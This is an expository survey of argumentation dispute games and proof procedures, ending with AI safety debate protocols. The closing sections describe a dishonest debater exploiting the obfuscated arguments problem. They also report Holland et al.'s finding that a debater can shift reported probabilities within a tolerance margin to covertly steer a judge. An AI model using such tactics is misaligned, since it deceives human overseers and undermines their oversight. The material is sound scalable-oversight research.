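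For rebuttals, Dunne and Bench-Capon translate a logical formula into an argument framework. The formula is made up of clauses that must all be true, such as "y or z" and "not y or z". The framework has an argument for the whole formula, one for each clause, one for each simple statement, and one for each statement's negation. Every clause attacks the formula. Each statement or negation attacks the clauses that contain it, because its truth would satisfy them. A statement and its negation also attack each other. PRO can defend the formula only by finding a consistent choice of statements and negations that satisfies every clause.

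In their example the clauses are "y or z", "y or not z", "not y or z" and "not y or not z", which cannot all be true. The dispute goes like this:

1. OPP attacks with the first clause and PRO replies with y, which also takes care of the second. OPP plays the third and PRO replies with z. OPP then plays the fourth, and PRO has to retract.
2. PRO answers the first clause with z instead. OPP plays the second clause. PRO cannot add y, since it has just abandoned y and z together, so it retracts again.
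3. PRO goes back to y, and OPP plays the third clause. PRO cannot add z for the same reason, and retracts a third time.
4. OPP plays the first clause again. PRO has now ruled out both y and z, so OPP wins on its fifteenth move of the dispute, counting both players' moves.

When OPP wins, no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, so its negation is a tautology. Dunne and Bench-Capon convert any such dispute, step by step, into a formal proof in Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus. The proof is longer than the dispute by at most two steps for each variable and one for each clause. It never uses Gentzen's *cut rule*, which lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion.

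Alasdair Urquhart had already shown that some tautologies have short proofs with the cut rule but only exponentially long ones without it. If OPP could rebut the corresponding arguments in few moves, the conversion would produce short proofs without the cut rule, which do not exist for these tautologies. So in infinitely many frameworks, even the shortest successful rebuttal takes exponentially many moves.

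The same limit applies to some proofs of sceptical acceptance. When all preferred extensions are stable, one can prove that x belongs to every preferred extension by adding a new argument that only x attacks and then rebutting the new argument.

Letting PRO retract only part of its position instead of starting again would not help much. Dunne and Bench-Capon calculate that it would shorten disputes by a polynomial factor at most. They leave open which additional moves would make the game more powerful, but they think it unlikely that any reasonable set of rules could keep every dispute short, because the existence of such rules would contradict the widely held conjecture that NP and coNP are different. Grounded semantics avoids this obstacle because the grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time.

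### Checking a proof by machine

A long strategy is also hard to check by hand. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* describes how to translate a dispute tree into a model that a model checker can examine. A state of the model records each player's latest argument, whose turn it is and which attacks the players have used. The players change the state by choosing attacks from the framework. For grounded semantics, the model checker tests the formula

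⟨⟨PRO⟩⟩ F ⋁ᵢ AG PROᵢ

This means that PRO can play so that, whatever OPP does, the dispute eventually stays forever at some argument i that PRO has moved, which is possible only if nothing attacks i. The formula needs no ban on repetition, because an endless dispute never settles on one argument.

Preferred semantics requires that no dispute end with one of OPP's arguments unanswered, and that no argument be used by both players anywhere in the strategy. The second condition rules out conflicts among PRO's arguments, because if one attacked another, OPP could play it too. Checking the second condition involves comparing different disputes, so the paper uses a more expressive logic that takes more computation. For ideal semantics, the model checker must also confirm that OPP could not defend any of its own arguments in the same way.

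All three formulas test whether PRO has *some* winning strategy. To check a particular proposed strategy, one could restrict PRO's actions in the model to the replies it prescribes and then run the same test.

The experiments used ten random frameworks for each setting and a 30-minute limit per test. The model checkers gave the same answers as specialised argumentation solvers but were much slower. For grounded semantics with 60 arguments, the average time was about 10 minutes when attacks were relatively sparse and 26 minutes when they were dense. With 80 arguments and dense attacks, the model checker ran out of time, while the solver CoQuiAAS took about 0.006 seconds. For preferred semantics, the model checker ran out of memory with only 10 arguments. In the grounded tests, the model checker spent most of its time generating the model's states before evaluating the formula.

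For grounded semantics, it is easier to check a labelling with its min-max numbers than to check a strategy. All attackers of an "in" argument must be "out" and have lower numbers, and each "out" argument must have an "in" attacker with a lower number. At n = 21, the check covers 64 attacks rather than 8,189 moves. Such a labelling is a compact proof for a machine, though a person may still prefer to raise objections one at a time.

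Caminada designed the Grounded Discussion Game for this kind of use. In 2015 he wrote that an implementation was under development and that he hoped to find out whether playing the game increases people's trust in the conclusions. His survey chapter proposes measuring users' confidence in a conclusion before and after they discuss it with the system. The mathematics supports the claim that the game is shorter, but neither work reports results from users, so the claim that it is more convincing is still a hypothesis in both.

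## Disputes in which the arguments are built during play

The games so far start from a complete list of arguments and attacks, which people in a real dispute rarely have. A medical system, for example, stores rules and patient data, and someone has to combine them before there is any argument to attack. People also think of arguments as they go, as AI debaters do, and bring in facts nobody had mentioned. When arguments are built during play, the players must search for each one, and the search may never end. Every proof so far has also depended on OPP running out of attacks, which is now harder to establish.

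### Rules, assumptions and contraries

*Assumption-based argumentation* (ABA) describes the material from which players build arguments. An ABA framework consists of:

- a language, which is a set of sentences
- rules such as p ← a, b, which means "p if a and b" (a rule with nothing after the arrow states a fact)
- assumptions, which are sentences that players may use without proof but that others may dispute
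- a *contrary* for each assumption, which is the sentence someone has to prove in order to attack it

An argument for a sentence is a deduction of that sentence from assumptions, using the rules. An argument attacks another if it concludes the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. In the version used here, no rule may have an assumption as its conclusion.

Players cannot attack a rule or a conclusion directly. If the rule p ← q has exceptions, its designer can add an assumption to it, such as "nothing counts against p", with ¬p as the contrary. Anyone who proves ¬p then defeats the argument for p.

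Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, give the example of an eye doctor who wants to offer laser surgery to Peter, a short-sighted student. The rules of the doctor's decision support system allow surgery if the patient is short-sighted, on the assumptions that he is not short of money and is not getting corrective lenses. Under another rule, a student is short of money, on the assumption that his parents are not rich. OPP can use this rule to attack the doctor's first assumption. PRO would have to prove that Peter's parents are rich, but nothing in the system supports that, so the argument for surgery fails. The system recommends an implanted lens instead. A doctor who knows that the parents are rich can see which assumption to correct.

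Dung's definition of an admissible set still applies, with assumptions in place of arguments. Using assumptions saves work because many arguments may share one, and PRO can defeat them all by defeating that assumption once.

### A dispute derivation step by step

Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2006), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*, gave a procedure that builds arguments while testing them. It works backwards from the claim to the assumptions. Working forwards would produce endless variants of the same attack, because adding an unused premise to a deduction gives another deduction. Working backwards finds only premises that contribute to the conclusion, and Dung and colleagues prove that arguments built this way are enough to test admissibility.

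Their *dispute derivation* keeps four records:

- P, the sentences that PRO still has to prove or defend
- O, the attacks that OPP is building, each listed as the set of sentences it still needs
- A, the assumptions on which PRO relies, called the *defence set*
- C, the *culprits*, which are the assumptions of OPP's that PRO has chosen to defeat

At the start P contains only the claim, and the other records are empty unless the claim is itself an assumption, in which case A contains it too. The procedure then repeatedly picks a sentence from P or from one of the attacks in O. There are four cases:

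1. **A sentence in P that is not an assumption.** PRO chooses one rule for it and replaces the sentence with the rule's premises. Any assumptions among them go into A. PRO may not choose a rule that needs a culprit, and does not have to defend again any assumption that is already in A.
2. **An assumption in P.** PRO removes it from P, and OPP starts an attack by adding its contrary to O.
3. **A sentence in an attack that is not an assumption.** OPP replaces it with the premises of *every* rule for it, which gives one version of the attack for each rule. The procedure drops any version whose rule needs a culprit. If there is no rule for the sentence, the attack fails.
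4. **An assumption in an attack.** PRO either ignores it and waits for a better target, or makes it a culprit. In the second case the attack leaves O, and PRO has to prove the culprit's contrary. PRO may not choose an assumption that is in A.

PRO succeeds when P and O are both empty. PRO needs only one rule for each sentence, while OPP may try every rule. Similarly, a winning strategy needs only one reply to each attack OPP could make.

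A small case shows how the records change. The letters now stand for sentences, not for the arguments of the running example. The assumptions are a, b and c, with contraries ¬a, ¬b and ¬c, and the rules are:

```
p ← a, b
¬a ← c
¬c ←
```

| Step | What happens | P | O | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PRO claims p | p | – | – | – |
| 1 | PRO replaces p with a and b | a, b | – | a, b | – |
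| 2 | OPP starts an attack on a | b | {¬a} | a, b | – |
| 3 | OPP replaces ¬a with c | b | {c} | a, b | – |
| 4 | PRO makes c the culprit | b, ¬c | – | a, b | c |
| 5 | PRO proves ¬c, which is a fact | b | – | a, b | c |
| 6 | OPP starts an attack on b | – | {¬b} | a, b | c |
| 7 | OPP finds no rule for ¬b | – | – | a, b | c |

PRO has proved p with the defence set {a, b}. If there were also a rule ¬b ← c, OPP could try to attack b from c at step 7. But c is already a culprit, so the procedure would drop the attack and PRO would not have to prove ¬c again.

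The record of defended assumptions also lets the procedure settle circular disputes. Suppose the only rules are ¬a ← b and ¬b ← a, so that a and b attack each other. PRO claims a, OPP attacks it from b, and PRO makes b the culprit. To prove ¬b, PRO needs a, which is already in A, so the derivation ends and PRO wins. If we add the rule p ← a, b and PRO claims p, PRO has to rely on both a and b. When OPP attacks a from b, PRO may not make b a culprit because b is in A, so PRO cannot prove p. The procedure finds this conflict during play, as do the games that keep a single record of PRO's commitments.

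PRO can also attack an argument that OPP hasn't finished. Suppose OPP's attack needs c and some sentence d that takes many more steps to prove. If PRO defeats c first, it defeats every way of completing the attack. But PRO's effort was unnecessary if OPP would have failed to prove d anyway.

PRO still has to choose its rules and culprits well, and a program must search through these choices. Dung and colleagues implemented the procedure in Prolog, a programming language that works backwards through rules and returns to an earlier choice when one fails. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) uses dialogues as proof procedures to compute and explain answers to queries when the stored information contradicts itself.

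### The abstract dispute tree

A derivation mixes the construction of arguments with the exchange of attacks. If we keep only the finished arguments, the derivation of p becomes this tree, in which each node gives the assumptions of an argument and then its conclusion:

```
{a, b} ⊢ p (PRO)
└── {c} ⊢ ¬a (OPP)
    └── { } ⊢ ¬c (PRO)
```

Dung and colleagues call this an *abstract dispute tree*. Despite its name, it corresponds to a winning strategy rather than to the tree of all disputes. Unlike the winning strategies in earlier sections, it may have infinite branches, which PRO wins because PRO always has an answer. OPP's attempt to attack b doesn't appear in the tree because it never became an argument.

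The tree is *admissible* if PRO's defence set contains none of the culprits, and that set is then an admissible set of assumptions. A tree without infinite branches is always admissible. If PRO attacked an assumption it also relied on, OPP could use the same argument against PRO. PRO would have to reply, and that reply would lead to another conflict of the same kind further down, and so on without end.

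Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, collect the conditions under which the same trees work for other semantics. If the tree is admissible and finite, PRO's claim is acceptable under grounded semantics, so the tree above proves p by that standard too. The tree for a in the circular case has an infinite branch, so it shows only that a belongs to some preferred extension. For ideal semantics, none of OPP's arguments in an admissible tree may have an admissible tree of its own.

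Every successful derivation has a corresponding admissible tree, so the procedure is sound. Dung and colleagues prove the converse, completeness, only for finite trees. Some infinite trees have a finite derivation, as in the circular case, but others do not. In a simplified version of one of their examples, there are infinitely many assumptions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and each attacks the one before it. PRO can defend a₀ with a₂, a₂ with a₄, and so on. The set {a₀, a₂, a₄, …} is admissible, but the derivation never finishes because each reply relies on a new assumption.

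Building arguments during play sometimes makes an infinite dispute manageable. Suppose that for every natural number n, OPP can attack q from an assumption s(n), and that ¬s(n) is a fact for every n. The tree then has infinitely many attacks on q, but the Prolog program uses a variable X in place of the numbers, so OPP attacks once from s(X) and PRO answers once with ¬s(X).

### When the search for an attack never ends

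Suppose a is an assumption and the only rule for its contrary is ¬a ← ¬a. An argument is a finite deduction from assumptions, and no such deduction leads to ¬a. Nothing attacks a, so a is acceptable even under grounded semantics and its abstract dispute tree is a single node.

The derivation nevertheless runs forever. OPP starts an attack with ¬a and keeps replacing ¬a with itself. PRO cannot intervene, because the attack never contains an assumption for PRO to defeat. The repetition bans of the earlier games do not help, since they apply to finished arguments. Checking for repeated sentences would stop this loop but not every infinite derivation, because with the rules f(0) ← f(1), f(1) ← f(2) and so on, every step produces a new sentence.

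*ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* deals with the problem by treating an endless construction as an *infinite argument*. Such an argument can attack others, and others can attack it, but it also attacks itself and so cannot belong to any admissible set. The paper motivates this with the behaviour of SWI-Prolog, a version of Prolog in practical use. In a slightly simplified form, the first of its two test programs is:

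```
a ← not b
b ← f(0)
f(n) ← f(n+1)    for every n
g ←
```

Here "not b" is an assumption whose contrary is b. The infinite argument for b blocks a, and SWI-Prolog gives no answer when asked about a because it gets stuck trying to prove b. The second program differs only in the rule for b, which becomes b ← not g, f(0). PRO can now defeat the infinite argument, because the fact g defeats its assumption "not g", and SWI-Prolog answers that a is true.

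Under this interpretation, the rule ¬a ← ¬a yields an infinite argument for ¬a. No argument attacks it except itself, so a is no longer in the grounded extension. The procedure's failure to prove a is therefore no longer a failure of completeness. But the search still runs forever, so it never gives an answer about a.

Completeness seems to require some such change. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, points out that when the logic for building arguments is undecidable, the search for counterarguments is in general not even semi-decidable. No program can then be relied on to confirm that an argument has no counterarguments whenever this is true.

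The paper on ω-groundedness proves that its procedure is sound and complete for grounded semantics if infinite arguments are included and the framework is *finitary*, meaning that each sentence is the conclusion of only finitely many rules. Soundness means that all of PRO's arguments in a successful derivation belong to the grounded extension. Completeness means that every sentence with an argument in the grounded extension has a successful derivation.

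To see what can go wrong otherwise, imagine arguments A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which attacks the next, and suppose that all the odd-numbered ones also attack B. The grounded extension grows by one argument at a time, first A₀, then A₂, then A₄. It can include B only after all the even-numbered arguments are in, which takes infinitely many stages. In general, no procedure could find and answer infinitely many attackers one at a time. A framework is *ω-grounded* if every argument in its grounded extension enters at some finite stage, and this one is not.

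Finitary ABA frameworks are always ω-grounded, because a finite argument that has a defence in such a framework also has a finite one. Suppose that some finite argument could be defended only by infinitely many others. OPP has finitely many rules to choose from at each step, so at any given depth it can have only finitely many partly built attacks. If the defending arguments could counter all the partial attacks at some depth, finitely many defenders would be enough. So at every depth they must fail to counter some partial attack, and such partial attacks can be linked into a single infinite attack that no defender counters. This contradicts the assumption that the defenders form a defence. The proof needs infinite arguments to be allowed, because otherwise this infinite attack would not count as an argument.

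The grounded procedure also makes PRO defend an assumption each time it uses it, even if that assumption is already in A. Without this requirement, PRO could prove a in the circular case by relying on a itself, although the grounded extension is empty. With the requirement, the derivation for a never succeeds. When a sentence *is* acceptable, PRO can avoid going in circles by numbering each accepted sentence by the stage at which it enters the grounded extension and using these numbers to choose its replies, much as in the standard grounded game.

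### When new information arrives

All these procedures build their arguments from a fixed set of rules and assumptions. Prakken considers disputes in which the players can add to it. In his example, Paul claims that his car is safer than Olga's because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul cites a scientific study that found cars with airbags to be safer, and adds that such studies are more reliable than occasional newspaper reports. Olga concedes this, but objects that Paul's car has a much higher top speed.

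Prakken judges such a dispute by the information available so far. This includes the arguments the players have made and anything they agreed on at the start. It may also include further arguments that follow from these, depending on how much inference the designer wants to allow. An argument is *provable* from this information if PRO has a winning strategy for it in the underlying argument game. A set of rules for the dispute, or *protocol*, should then meet two conditions:

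- It is *sound* if, whenever PRO wins, its opening argument is provable from the information so far.
- It is *fair* if, once new information makes the opening argument provable, PRO can win however OPP continues, as long as nobody adds more information.

Fairness takes the place of completeness. It applies only where PRO has a winning strategy with finitely many disputes, since nobody can finish playing out an infinite strategy. OPP may still have replies to make, as long as PRO can answer them, so PRO doesn't have to be ahead immediately.

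One could satisfy both conditions by playing the underlying game from scratch after each move and announcing its result. Several earlier systems define winning in this way. Prakken objects that this approach does the work twice and is hard for users to follow. It would also leave no reason to regulate the players' moves, since they could just as well say anything. He would rather determine the winner from the dispute itself, so that a player wins by making a move to which the other has no legal reply based on the information so far.

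This criterion works for two natural protocols while the information is fixed, but fails when the information changes. In one of them, each player may reply only once to each of the other's moves. In Prakken's example, a dispute about a diagnosis, PRO opens with an explanation, OPP offers a competing one, and PRO rebuts it with a new observation. But according to a rule that both players accept, the new observation is also evidence against PRO's explanation. OPP cannot point this out because it has already used its one reply to PRO's opening. PRO wins with an argument that is not provable, so the protocol is unsound. If the observation had been available from the start, OPP could have used it in its first reply.

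The other protocol lets players backtrack, but only within the current line of dispute. It can be unfair to PRO, as in this dispute about a claim a, with the moves numbered in order:

```
1. a (PRO)
└── 2. b, so not a (OPP)
    ├── 3. c, so not b (PRO)
    │   └── 4. d, so not c (OPP)
    └── 5. d, so not b (PRO)
        └── 6. e, so not d (OPP)
```

PRO had no answer to move 4, so it went back and tried another reply to move 2, this time using d itself. OPP's answer at move 6 defeats d, and it also gives PRO the answer to move 4 that it lacked. PRO's claim is now provable from what the players have said. But move 4 belongs to a line that PRO has left, and the protocol does not let it return, so PRO can no longer win without new information.

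Prakken repairs this by letting players reply to any of the other player's earlier moves, provided the reply is *relevant*. To define relevance, he labels the moves made so far in or out by the usual rules, treating replies as attackers. A new move is relevant if it changes the label of PRO's opening move. In the example, PRO can now answer move 4 with "e, so not d". That puts move 4 out, move 3 in, move 2 out and the opening move in. OPP has no reply based on the information so far, so PRO wins.

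Relevance also keeps players from pursuing points that no longer matter. After PRO's reply to move 4, for example, another attack on move 5 would change nothing, because PRO's case now depends on move 3.

Prakken proves that these *liberal disputes* are sound and fair. When PRO wins, its opening move is *in*, and one can extract a winning strategy from the moves that gave it that status. Fairness holds because PRO can always go back and correct a mistake, but this freedom also lets the discussion jump between topics and lose focus. The proofs assume that players make one move at a time and never withdraw information.

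A win in such a dispute is provisional, because the loser may still produce a new fact if the surrounding procedure allows it. This suits some settings better than others. Prakken notes that in several kinds of civil case, arguments the parties could have made but did not are legally irrelevant.

### Players with private knowledge

Players may also withhold things they know. Fan and Toni model a dialogue between two agents who may each have their own rules and assumptions. One agent puts forward a claim, and the agents can then state rules, assumptions or contraries, or pass. Everything they state goes into a shared ABA framework, and the dialogue succeeds if the claim is acceptable in that framework. An assumption may have several contraries, because the agents may disagree about what contradicts it.

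PRO and OPP are roles in this model, not the agents themselves, and the agents can construct arguments together. For p, one agent might know the rule p ← a, b and the other the fact ¬c. Neither needs to know a whole argument before the dialogue starts.

Fan and Toni restrict the legal moves so that a limited check at the end is enough to show that a dialogue succeeds. They prove that their dialogues are sound for admissible, grounded and ideal semantics by translating a successful dialogue into an abstract dispute tree of the corresponding kind. But this soundness is relative to what the agents have said, and the agents may be untruthful or state rules they have made up.

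Agents can also distort the result by staying silent. Suppose they have stated the rules p ← a, b and ¬a ← c, and only one of them knows the fact ¬c. If that agent keeps quiet, p fails, although it would succeed if they pooled everything they knew. If instead neither agent had mentioned the rule ¬a ← c, p would succeed without anyone having tested a against it. Dung and Thang made the soundness of a dispute depend on OPP's moves, and an agent can only make the moves it knows about and is willing to reveal.

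Knowing which agent is better informed would help, but "better informed" is hard to define when new information can overturn old conclusions. Caminada (2011), in *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*, explains that one cannot simply compare the agents' conclusions, because an agent may draw more of them only because it lacks the information that would refute some. For example, an agent that knows only the rule p ← a, b will accept p, while one that also knows ¬a ← c, but not the fact ¬c, will reject p despite knowing more. A later paper of the same title by Caminada and Sakama discusses several formal criteria for comparing agents' knowledge and finds that each has advantages and disadvantages.

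## How AI debate protocols expand and prune a tree of claims

A player can only raise the objections it can find. This matters even more in AI debate, where play covers only a tiny part of the *claim tree*, which contains claims, the subclaims that support them, and challenges. The papers call the debaters Alice and Bob, A and B, or prover and estimator. Here, PRO defends the opening claim and OPP disputes it.

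### One path through the tree

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, PRO and OPP see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The verdict is their training reward, and they learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. PRO says Alaska and OPP says Bali. PRO objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and OPP replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A child node is any statement a debater could make next. By choosing one, the debater prunes all the others, such as the point that Bali has nicer beaches. A debater who changes its answer loses. If PRO had responded to Bali with "Hawaii", it would have admitted that Bali was a good enough reply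 to Alaska.

The debate ends when the debaters reach a length limit, or when one of them resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It can continue after the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport.

To find out what such a game could achieve with perfect play, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. PRO can then win a debate about a question q exactly when

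∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, PRO has an opening statement such that, whatever OPP replies, PRO has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

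Irving and colleagues illustrate the saving with counting primes. Suppose PRO claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are six, so PRO must also give a wrong count for at least one half of the range. OPP points to that half, PRO has to give counts for *its* two halves, and they continue until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | PRO's count | True count | PRO's counts for the two halves | OPP disputes |
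|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up and that 15 is not prime. OPP needs four choices for 16 numbers and about 20 for a million.

### Subclaims and cross-examination

The prime game is an example of *recursive debate*. PRO splits its claim into subclaims and OPP chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one the judge can check directly. Every child node supports its parent, whereas in the holiday debate a child could be a counterargument. OPP adds no nodes and only chooses the path through the tree.

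PRO can abuse this by changing the meaning of its words from one branch to another. Suppose PRO claims that one person can finish a job in March, because the job takes 20 days and one person has 20 days free. In fact the job takes two people 20 days. If OPP disputes the first subclaim, PRO can win by saying that it meant days of work by a team of two. If OPP disputes the second, PRO can win by saying that it meant days of work by one person.

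Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with a 2020 remedy called *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question an independent copy of its opponent that has not seen the earlier messages. Here OPP can ask a copy of PRO what "day" means. The copy has not seen which subclaim OPP disputed, and whichever meaning it gives, one of the subclaims is false.

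The credulous game had a similar problem, since PRO could win two disputes using arguments that attack each other, and the remedy was to compare the finished disputes. Cross-examination lets OPP test PRO's consistency without playing the other branches. In theory, it expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

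### Obfuscated arguments

OPP wins the prime game because it can count the primes in each half and see which count is wrong. If it could not count them, it would know that PRO had made a false claim but not where to challenge it. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which PRO splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither debater can tell which is false.

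*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard example, which uses a number N that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. PRO nevertheless claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and N into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. OPP would have to factor N to choose a range that contains a factor. If OPP guesses, the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, and PRO wins.

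Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In this example, lying is easy and refuting the lie by the rules of the game is practically impossible. Barnes had already found that such arguments arose in experiments, so the problem is not limited to cryptography.

A tree with 2,048 branches, like the winning strategy for A in Caminada's family of frameworks, shows the size of the effect. Suppose PRO's claim has two subclaims, each of these has two more, and so on for eleven levels, and one of the 2,048 leaves is false. An OPP who knows where the flaw is chooses correctly at every level and always exposes it, while an OPP who chooses at random finds it once in 2,048 plays on average, because the probability of eleven correct guesses in a row is (1/2)¹¹.

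In the other 2,047 plays, the judge sees a challenge followed by a true leaf, just as if PRO were honest. Suppose the judge initially thinks PRO's tree is equally likely to have no false leaf or exactly one. If PRO beats a random challenger, the judge's confidence that it has none should rise from 50% to only 50.01%, compared with 100% if PRO beats an informed challenger.

Guessing works better when an argument has many flaws, so the dangerous arguments are those that a single hidden mistake can overturn. If a tenth of the leaves were false, a random challenger would find one in a tenth of its plays, and 22 independent plays would expose PRO about 90% of the time.

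### Writing out the whole argument

In *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by making PRO show all its work. With cross-examination, the protocol is short:

1. PRO writes out every step of the computation that leads to its answer, including the human judgements it relies on.
2. OPP names one step that it considers wrong, or accepts them all.
3. The judge checks only the step that OPP named.

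The child nodes are now the steps of a written record, and OPP prunes all but one. OPP can check each step itself, so it does not have to guess. In the tree above, PRO would write out all 2,048 leaves, OPP would check them, and the judge would look at one.

The name refers to the two kinds of effort that the protocol limits, the honest debater's and the judge's. If the computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less time and consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is. In a second version, PRO states what the computation looks like halfway through, OPP picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until a single step is left. This version uses neither the full record nor cross-examination.

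Human judgements are often uncertain, so a third version has PRO state probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, PRO leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If OPP disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters, and PRO wins if their answers are close enough to its estimate. The honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this probability. The protocol needs more human judgements when small changes in the raters' answers could have a larger effect on the final result, and if the result is too sensitive, it doesn't save any judgements.

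The length of the record limits doubly-efficient debate, which only works for arguments that a person could in principle check by reading them from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is too long for the system to write. Exploring only part of the tree avoids writing out the full version, but it brings back the problem of finding the flaw.

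### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate* allows OPP to doubt an argument without saying where the mistake is. PRO first answers the question, and OPP gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. PRO says whether OPP's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
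2. OPP estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. PRO gains if the new estimates imply that the old probability was wrong in the direction PRO predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. PRO chooses the subclaim with which to continue.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and the players compare the verdict with OPP's final estimate. The possible gains and losses grow each round so that an honest PRO can make up for earlier losses once the truth is revealed.

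In this game PRO chooses the path, whereas in recursive debate OPP does. PRO has to find a mistake in OPP's probabilities, and if neither debater can find a mistake anywhere, OPP wins.

In the earlier tree with one false leaf, suppose that neither debater knows which leaf is false. OPP gives PRO's main claim a probability of 0, then gives each of the first two subclaims a 1/2 chance of being false, each of the next four a 1/4 chance, and each leaf a 1/2,048 chance. These estimates are consistent, so PRO gains nothing on the way down. At the bottom, PRO can bet that its leaf is more likely to be true than OPP thinks. It gains 1/2,048 if the leaf is true and loses 2,047/2,048 if it is false, so its average gain is zero.

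Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. They call a decomposition *ρ-stable* if small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the claim. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρε. In a debate of depth d:

- If PRO can answer every subclaim correctly and its decomposition is ρ-stable, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever OPP does.
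- Whatever PRO does, some strategy for OPP holds PRO's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that PRO answers correctly. OPP can make η smaller by computing more.

A PRO that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half of what an honest PRO can secure. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments, and a PRO with a correct but fragile argument may lose. The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, corrects an error in the earlier preprint's definition of stability.

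The tree with 2,048 leaves is not stable enough to benefit much. Its main claim needs both subclaims to be true, so an error in either one overturns it, and ρ is 2. If the tree had no flaw and OPP made the same estimates as before, an honest PRO would gain 1/2,048 per debate. A dishonest PRO gains nothing, so the protocol rewards honesty, but the difference may take thousands of debates to show in training. Recursive debate with a random challenger needs about as many debates.

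The advantage appears when a conclusion would still hold if some of its evidence were wrong. Suppose a claim holds if most of twelve studies support it, and eight do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives ρ = 4. Three levels of such claims produce 12³ = 1,728 leaves, but the number of debates needed for training depends on 4³ = 64. If the claim required all twelve studies to be right, ρ would be 12 and there would be no advantage.

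This requires more computation from OPP. The bound on the size of its strategy contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 800 billion for twelve. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for OPP exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so in practice OPP would have to learn the strategy in training.

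### What the judge reads, and what else the judge learns

A human judge's time is expensive, and in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits of a debate the judge has to read. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose the answer to a question depends on a circuit of m simple logic gates, each with two inputs. PRO writes down the value of every gate, and OPP names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ m bits to identify that gate, then three more for its value and its two inputs. That makes 14 bits for a circuit of 2,048 gates.

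The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads k bits of a debate, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^k different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so k must be at least log₂ n. If the judge can choose at random and is wrong at most a third of the time, this bound falls by at most three bits.

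The main theorem goes further and shows that if a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle a problem, then another debate can settle it with a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits. The second debate extends the first by having PRO write out how the original judge would reach a verdict and OPP name a step that is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20 queries, which is close to the minimum for an input of that size. By their formula, a verdict that takes a circuit of n² gates to compute would require about 43. Both numbers are tiny, but a bit that records a difficult human judgement may take much longer to check than to read.

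The same idea applies to Caminada's framework with 44 arguments. PRO could label every argument, and OPP could name one whose label breaks the rules for in and out. No argument there has more than two attackers, so the judge would read at most nine bits, six for the argument's name and three for the labels. That is enough only if OPP would have found any mistake. Without OPP, the judge could check all 64 attacks.

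A judge who reads less of the debate can still come away with more than the answer to its question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the version of doubly-efficient debate in which PRO states probabilities. OPP disputes a probability only if it is off by more than a certain margin, so PRO can shift its reported probabilities within that margin to hint at something the judge never asked about. Holland et al. prove that these small shifts hardly affect PRO's chance of winning, while the information they convey can build up over many rounds. In their example, PRO argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that suggests neglected maintenance.

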